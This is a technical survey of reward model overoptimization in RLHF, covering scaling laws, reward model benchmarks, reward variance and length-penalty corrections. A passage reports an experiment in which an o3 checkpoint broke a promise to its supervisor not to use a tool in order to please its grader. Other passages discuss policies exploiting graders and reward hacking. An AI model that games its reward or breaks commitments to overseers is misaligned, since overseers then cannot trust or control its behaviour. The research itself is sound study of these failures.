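The gold score can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference comparisons. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries to get the gold score. With all three algorithms they tried, the score rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with a loose limit on KL often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

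The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. So the hump looks robust, but the evidence for one formula over the other is weak.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four shapes for a best-of-n curve: the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. With Wahi's toy proxies, the true reward rose and then fell when the proxy broke, and fell from the start when the proxy was invalid. A curve that falls and then rises complicates diagnosis, because a developer who tried only small values of n would discard a proxy that works well under stronger selection.

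The paper's theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose proxy scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true reward is x − 0.4x¹⁰ + 0.1x¹⁰⁰, which dips at high scores and recovers at the very top. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.46 at n = 1, 0.72 at n = 8 and 0.68 at n = 100, and it climbs back toward 0.70 as n increases further. The theorem needs some limit on how often the true reward changes direction as the proxy score rises. Without one, observing a single peak doesn't rule out others.

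### Reward models that stayed near chance

Some of the reward models in Gao's study were invalid from the start, although they don't appear in the well-known curves. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them gained little.

Guessing at random on a pairwise comparison gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, and those trained on 8,000 reached 0.655. To check whether the models had needed more training steps, Gao's group trained them on the same 2,000 comparisons for four passes. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score did not change. Optimizing the policy further wouldn't have helped either, because there was hardly any signal to optimize, so the fix was to train the reward models on more data.

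They also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that both performed near chance, and left them out of the scaling curves. Leaving them out was reasonable for fitting a formula, but it means the curves describe only proxies that had already passed a test of initial validity.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is not universal. Gao's group were surprised that larger reward models did not pass it with far fewer comparisons. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they suspected an artefact of their setup. In a later experiment with smaller models, 1,000 comparisons were enough to train a useful reward model.

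### What fresh labels repair

That experiment concerned a common remedy for overoptimization, which is to stop partway, collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues had worked out what their formula implies for it. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains

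(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Multiplying by k and using log(d/k) = log d − log k gives the total:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabelling over k rounds adds βd log k compared with a single round. If β is 0.2 and d is 3, four rounds add about 0.83, but if β is zero, they add nothing. The α term doesn't change, so fresh labels repair breakage but don't reduce noise. This conclusion doesn't depend on the unit of KL, because changing the unit moves β and d in opposite directions and leaves their product the same.

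This conclusion depends on the assumptions. Taken literally, the formula implies that adding rounds would bring unlimited improvement, but Gao's group expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough. They also assumed that α stays constant. A developer who pools the labels from all rounds trains each new reward model on more data than the last, which could well reduce the noise too.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting 1,000 new comparisons per round. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and went below zero. After four rounds, each starting again from the reference policy, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round,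 but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

One of their experiments helps to separate the two faults. In one version, each new reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so it had no more data than the original, but the data came from outputs of the policy optimized in the previous round. The gold score stopped collapsing at high KL. More data can't explain that, so the original reward model must have failed largely on outputs it had not seen, as the reading of β would suggest. (This version used four random seeds and the others used eight.) Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did better still, probably because the extra data made the reward models more accurate generally.

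Fresh labels did not fix a policy that was already badly overoptimized. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, so further training had little variation to learn from. A developer who repairs the proxy may therefore still need to discard the policy.

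### How much optimization the data can support

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization in Gao's study, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the developer allows, then the achievable gain in gold score grows in proportion to

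√min(log M, K)

Training a policy on preferences can be modeled as picking the best response from a set whose qualities are normally distributed. The best of m such responses is, on average, about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of 2M. The KL budget sets a separate limit. Always picking the best of m equally likely responses uses log m nats of KL divergence, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K responses. The lower of these two limits determines the gain.

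The full upper bound is

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad's group also construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound, including when the labels are noisy.

They advise increasing K in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, while a larger one lets optimization continue after the policy has exhausted that information, which risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The advice is more useful for deciding how fast to raise the budget than where to start, because nobody knows p. With 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 if every response is relevant to every prompt and 6.9 if one in a hundred is.

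Aouad's group tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached under best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

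However, plain log M explained 99.0%. Log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 here, and a square root is almost a straight line over such a short interval, so the two are hard to tell apart. The square root fit the larger proxies better when the labels were free of noise, while plain log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better when they were noisy. It seems safe to conclude that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly, but the exact law is less certain.

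The test also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted responses exponentially instead of using best-of-n, but they did not train a policy or use human labels.

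### Limits of the gold-model experiments

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. It gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge", which most people would consider the right answer to the riddle. When a gold score falls, the experiment has directly measured only a disagreement between two reward models. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may also share errors, in which case the gold score would keep rising while people liked the answers less. Their setup deliberately excludes another source of error, flaws in human labels.

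A safe KL budget for one method may also be wrong for another. OpenAI reports in a companion post about measuring Goodhart's law that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same KL. Both policies would then be equally far from the reference policy by that measure, but reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. When Gao's group plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The proxy score is probably the better axis for comparing methods.

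The curves also come from policies too weak to work out how the reward model scores them. Gao's group left out adversarial Goodhart for this reason and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could manipulate the proxy deliberately. Newer models can at least partly reason about their graders, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) finds that this affects what the models do.

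A model that tries to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark's group therefore set what the grader rewards against what the developers want. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If each copy does what it has learned the grader rewards, then beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour.

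They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

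The trend also appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints were just more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

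Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of the tasks. They also did not plot gold scores against KL, so nobody knows yet how a policy that can guess where the reward model's errors are would affect an overoptimization curve. There is some reason to expect gold scores to turn down more sharply. The policies in Gao's study found the errors by trial and error, which may be why their gold scores declined smoothly. Such a policy could exploit the errors without that search, and a curve fitted to its earlier behaviour would not predict the decline.

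## Reward model benchmarks

Gao and colleagues could plot overoptimization curves because their gold model could score any output. Most developers have only a collection of human preference labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full RLHF run, followed by tests of the resulting model, the gold-standard way to evaluate a reward model, but this is prohibitively expensive. The usual substitute is held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score on preference pairs it wasn't trained on. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. RewardBench, the most widely used public benchmark, ranks reward models this way.

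Held-out accuracy is a measure of initial validity. If proxy and target are jointly normal with correlation r, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Proxy A, the noisy one with a correlation of about 0.32, would rank 60% of pairs correctly. A correlation of 0.71 gives 75%. Proxy B, which scores answers by length, ranks every pair correctly as long as no answer exceeds 300 words. A benchmark built from ordinary answers would therefore put B 40 points ahead of A, although only B can make the target fall.

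### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold–proxy pairs. They optimized policies by best-of-n and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. They scored each result as the gold-score gain from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model with the same settings.

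Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Wen's group calls the link weak, though these correlations seem too high for that description. They may well be lower for reward models that differ in other ways, because the models tested differed only in the amount of random label noise in their training data, and accuracy is well suited to detecting noise.

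Reward models with similar accuracy also led to policies of quite different quality, so accuracy did not separate merely noisy proxies from those that broke. If noise were the only problem, accuracy would determine r by the formula above, and the target would gain r² for each unit of proxy gain. Several best-of-n results did not fit that relation. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as n grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some of those proxies were about as accurate as proxies for the first gold model.

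The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results better when they compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimizes harder, so the reward model scores good answers for more of the run. Drawing the test answers from the policy did not consistently improve the predictions. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation under PPO from 0.64 to at most 0.69. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results.

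### Designing a better benchmark

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a better test design. They chose mathematics because its answers are right or wrong, so disagreement between raters cannot affect the results. For each of 14 public reward models, they calculated a "degree of overoptimization", γ, from two best-of-n curves. The first curve shows the true reward of answers selected using the gold standard, and the second shows the true reward of answers selected using the reward model. γ is the area between the curves divided by the area under the first, so a perfect reward model has a γ of zero.

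The name is a little misleading, because γ also counts reward that a noisy proxy never gained. If a perfect proxy's curve is a straight line with slope √2, as Choi's formula implies, then over the range Kim's group used, up to n = 1,024, γ is 0.86 for the shallow proxy from the discussion of Gao's formulas and 0.52 for the steep one. The shallow proxy gets the worse figure even though it never overoptimizes, because the steep one starts to decline only beyond this range. Within the range, γ mostly reflects initial validity.

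Measuring γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 cheaper test designs by how much of the variation in γ each explained. With a policy specialized in mathematics, they found that:

- The right and wrong answers should differ in little besides correctness. RewardBench pairs human-written solutions with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, and this design explained 3% of the variation. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), about half the length of machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well or badly for reasons unrelated to mathematics. After GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions step by step, and with wrong answers drawn from many models, the figure was 82%.
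- Each prompt needs several comparisons. Testing the right answer against nine wrong ones raised the figure to 94%.
- The answers should come from a variety of models. Three wrong answers from different models gave 92%, while three restyled versions of one wrong answer gave 21%.

They also warn against making γ the goal of benchmark design. One design that explained close to 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. With only 14 reward models, that difference could easily be due to chance. The warning is still reasonable, since γ comes from best-of-n and a benchmark tuned to match it may suit only that method.

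Developers can also optimize for an existing benchmark by repeatedly keeping whichever reward model scores best on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of this. Malik's group trained their own reward models without tuning them to either the original RewardBench or the new version. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the group's own, and the group suggest that some of those developers may have fitted their models to the original.

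### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then used each to choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.87. Choosing among 16 answers is light optimization (a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats), so the gain depends largely on the proxy's initial validity.

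Benchmark scores predicted results less clearly under reinforcement learning. Malik et al. used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. Above that range, higher benchmark scores made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60. The policy scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show whether a policy peaked and then got worse.

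Some high-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. This was clearest when the reward model and policy descended from different fine-tuned models. The policy was a Tulu model, and reward models built on Llama Instruct did badly with it even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's recipe on their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

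RewardBench 2 does not establish why lineage matters. A reward model may be accurate on average over the benchmark's answers from 20 models and still judge one particular policy's answers poorly. In that case, the benchmark would have missed low initial validity. But a reward model can also rank a policy's answers correctly and still train that policy badly.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

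Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. It makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average, so if all of the policy's usual answers get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability. The table shows their true quality and the scores from three reward models.

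| | True quality | Wide | Narrow | Wide, with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance of scores | | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Initial speed of improvement | | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The last row shows how fast average quality rises at the start of training, relative to training with the wide model, when the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. The wide and narrow models rank the answers identically, but the policy learns a tenth as fast from the narrow one. The third reward model confuses the two middle answers, yet the policy still learns eight times faster from it than from the narrow one.

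*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to 1/∛V, where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. The bound applies to both the proxy score and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

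In their main experiment, Razin's group trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with seven different rewards, all normalized to a common scale. Five came from reward models that ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The other two were the gold reward and a compressed version of it, which kept its rankings but put the scores closer together. True reward rose much more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies raised true reward more than the gold reward did. With longer training, however, true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

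After one pass, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because two of the seven rewards were perfectly accurate and had the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judge models that supply the reward for a policy answering science questions. One 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of answers but gave nearly the same reward to all four answers in a group responding to the same prompt. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose rewards varied more, trained the best policy. The difference in variation is a plausible explanation, but it is not firmly established because the paper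 examined only eight groups per judge.

A developer who sees no improvement after a short run might mistake a low-variance reward model for an invalid one, but the proxy score helps to tell them apart. With low variance, the proxy score barely rises either, and the developer can train for longer or spread the scores out. With an invalid reward model, the proxy score can climb while the true reward stays flat. Razin and colleagues saw this with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model. It had the highest variance for every policy they tried and produced the largest gains in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

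### Rare answers with high scores

Accuracy is an average, so an error on a very rare answer hardly affects it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, concludes that low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the optimized policy falls short of the best achievable one.

Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 1.1. The reference policy gives that answer once in a million times, so the average error is about one millionth. A test set would probably miss the bad answer, as with proxy B's rare 500-word answers. But the policy that maximizes the proxy gives that answer every time, so it earns a true reward of zero. Collecting ten times as much data would not rule out the problem, because the bad answer could be ten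 times rarer.

Training may never find such an answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect a training run of fixed length, because each answer influences the update in proportion to its probability. This is consistent with Fluri's result, which concerns what a policy could reach, not what it reaches in limited time. The guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. In the simplest version of their model, each extra unit of training time makes the maximum probability allowed for these answers about 22,000 times smaller. The condition is probably stricter than necessary, but it provides little assurance for long runs.

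*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained against judges that favored particular wording or answers that praised themselves. After a certain point, the proxy reward kept rising on both datasets while a clean version of the reward fell or levelled off. No hacking appeared in two other settings. The paper's hypothesis is that the policy rarely produced the behavior the judges in those settings favored, and that it might have found it with many more training steps.

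### Newer tests of the link

Studies from 2026 mostly found that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the gain in true reward. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the worse answers all score below the policy's average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. The modified version usually predicted the gain better, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

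*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations from 0.03 to 0.37 for three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users' preferences. Unlike in Malik's study, best-of-n did no better than PPO. However, all the correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With so few, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out a rationale before choosing the better answer. On three benchmarks, the two models' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. Lai's group then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's average score across eight benchmarks improved from 53.9 to 59.1, while the other's performance collapsed.

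The reward models' rationales gave warning of the collapse, but their accuracy did not. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each rationale with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it contains a bulleted list. Such a reward model passes the test as long as good answers happen to have lists. A policy can then earn reward by adding lists, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

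When only correct choices with sound reasons counted, reward models' scores had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Those figures cover only a handful of reward models, so a single collapsed policy can dominate the correlation, and Lai's group had trained some of the models specifically to give sound reasons. A model's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. Still, reading the reasons is one of the few checks that can detect a fragile proxy before anyone optimizes against it.

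### What low and high accuracy establish

Near-chance accuracy on a policy's own answers is good evidence that a reward model is invalid for that policy. Gao's reward models with too little training data failed in this way. However, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still improve the policy quickly if it gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a reward model. A small test set is a more common problem. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the 60% accuracy of proxy A, which is weak but usable, would be only two standard errors above chance.

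High accuracy rules out much less. Malik and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. It shows that the reward model can rank the kinds of answers in the test, but the optimized policy may give other kinds. Developers can test the reward model on those by labeling some of the optimized policy's answers. Accuracy on these answers, like the correlation, can drop merely because the scores are close together, so the developer also has to compare the average quality of the two policies' answers.

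## The length penalty

A developer who knows how a reward model errs can try to correct the error before optimizing. The best-known error is a preference for long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF raised reward mainly by making answers longer, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement. The paper traced the bias mainly to reward models, which learn it from preference data.

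The usual correction is to subtract a penalty for length. The developer can then check on audit data that the scores no longer depend on length and that accuracy has held up. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can pass such checks and still make the optimized policy worse.

### Training with three penalties

Lamparth's group trained the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each and 600 training steps per run.

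| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. The model also gave a probability that each TriviaQA answer was right, and the AUROC measures how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

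The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU unchanged. But at λ = 8 the model got far fewer trivia questions right, and its confidence was higher but less predictive of which answers were right. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The runs with λ = 0 are the control. Reinforcement learning can change a model's accuracy and confidence, so comparing the penalized models only with the untrained model would mix the effect of the penalty with that of training. The control runs used the same policy, reward model, prompts and number of steps. Accuracy and confidence barely changed in them, so the penalty caused the decline in the other runs.

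How it did so is less clear. Lamparth's group suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words, and that reward models favour confident answers anyway. Leng and colleagues had found that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher stated confidence, but Lamparth's group did not test whether confidence earned more reward in these runs. Rising confidence also explains little of the increase in overconfidence. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from the fall in accuracy, and a shift toward confidence may not be the reason accuracy fell.

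The stronger penalty also did more than correct a bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to undo that. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have limited the growth. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance with four seeds. The harm became clear only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length, and its size is still uncertain, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52.

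Results from other models provide some support. In 2025, Miao and colleagues trained three larger models with the same kind of penalty, and the judged quality of the answers still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage. The researchers did not check whether the unpenalized policy refused as often.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the penalized reward was a poor guide to factual accuracy from the start or became one as optimization changed the policy. It would have helped to score the untrained model's trivia answers with the penalized reward and check whether the correct ones scored higher.

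### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized on the original proxy with one optimized on the corrected proxy. They check whether the target changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed. An unwanted feature does not itself affect the target, although it may be correlated with things that do.

| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
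|---|---|---|
| Target rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Target stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Target falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

If TriviaQA accuracy is the target and stated confidence is an unwanted feature, the run at λ = 8 replaced one bias with another. In 2023, Li and colleagues showed similar behaviour in image classifiers, where suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

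Overcorrection can happen because the penalty is too strong or because length carried real information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a length correction, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. To find out which is the cause, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of weaker penalties. If one of them gives a better policy than no penalty, the original was too strong. If none does, length was informative and rescaling the penalty won't help.

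Removing an informative feature can turn a usable proxy into an invalid one. In one case that Lamparth and colleagues review, Singhal and colleagues rebalanced a preference dataset to remove the tendency for longer answers to win. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. If proxy and target were jointly normal, their correlation would have fallen from about 0.35 to 0.08. When Bu and colleagues used the same method on the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

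### One audit score, opposite results

Held-out accuracy revealed the damage in that case, but audit data can also miss it completely. Suppose a length penalty has removed a proxy's dependence on length, and the remaining proxy is

0.5 × quality + 0.5 × confidence

Quality is the target. Training maximizes the proxy minus b times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger KL coefficient b means gentler optimization. If the features are normally distributed under the reference policy, training shifts their averages by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by b. For quality, this gives

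shift in quality = [0.5 × Var(quality) + 0.5 × Cov(quality, confidence)] / b

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and confidence has a variance of 4. If confident answers tend to be slightly better under the reference policy, with a covariance of 0.5, quality rises by (0.5 + 0.25)/b = 0.75/b. If they tend to be worse, with a covariance of −1.5, quality changes by (0.5 − 0.75)/b = −0.25/b. Confidence varies more than quality, so raising confidence is the easier way to raise the proxy, and in the second case doing so lowers quality.

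Now suppose the developer audits the proxy on a fixed benchmark of answers from other models, where quality and confidence have the same variances but are unrelated. The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.45 whichever policy the developer later trains, because neither the benchmark nor the proxy depends on that choice.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any KL coefficient, there are four reference policies for which the audit data, proxy, correction and target are all the same, yet the correction has a different outcome for each: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Any score computed from the audit data therefore has the same value in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audited output. Adding more questions or measuring more features on the audit data doesn't help distinguish them.

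Their construction uses the same arithmetic. Removing a weight of 1 on length changes the average of every other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by b. The following covariances produce the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Covariance of length and quality | Covariance of length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/b | 0 |
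| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/b | +0.5/b |
| Substitution | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25/b | +0.5/b |
| Overcorrection | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5/b | 0 |

The published proof gives the second unwanted feature a positive covariance with length, so the penalty reduces that feature. The definitions count a change in either direction, but few people would call a reduction in an unwanted feature a new bias. The table reverses only the sign of that covariance, which makes the example more natural, and the theorem still holds.

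### When audit data are enough

The theorem applies only when the audit data do not come from the reference policy. In the example with quality and confidence, the correlation between proxy and quality on the reference policy's own outputs is 0.61 in the first case and −0.35 in the second. The second proxy was therefore invalid for that policy before any optimization. The benchmark did not reveal this because it consisted of other models' answers.

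Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge the limit. If the audit data come from the reference policy and the developer knows b, the developer can estimate the optimized policy's averages without training it, by weighting each audited output in proportion to e^(proxy/b). The method works only for light optimization. With normally distributed scores, if training raises the average proxy score by k standard deviations, the effective sample size falls to e^(−k²) of the original. An audit of 500 outputs then has an effective size of about 184 when k is 1, nine when k is 2, and less than one when k is 3. For heavier optimization, the developer needs outputs from the optimized policy.

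Accuracy doesn't measure changes in how widely the scores spread, even when the audit data come from the right policy. These changes affect training, as the wide and narrow reward models showed, and subtracting a penalty usually causes them. If a correction halved every score, training would behave as if b had doubled. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

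In their other theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that the developer can always separate the four outcomes by also measuring the target and every listed unwanted feature on the outputs of both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the same measurements define the outcomes, but it specifies a useful test. The developer optimizes against the proxy with and without the correction, by best-of-n or a short training run, and compares the two sets of outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and repeating the test with a reference policy of a different lineage.

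### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of test to two published length corrections, using five reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model, with and without a correction. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school math problems from GSM8K.

One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

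A small example shows how this can happen. A simple question has answers of 100 and 120 words, both scoring 1, and an essay question has answers of 400 and 420 words, both scoring 4. Score and length are almost perfectly correlated across the four answers, although both answers to each question score the same. Subtracting one point per 100 words reduces the overall correlation to about −0.07, but the longer answer to each question now scores 0.2 less than the shorter one, so best-of-n always picks the shorter one. Something similar may have happened on AlpacaEval, where the correlation within prompts ended up negative for four of the five reward models.

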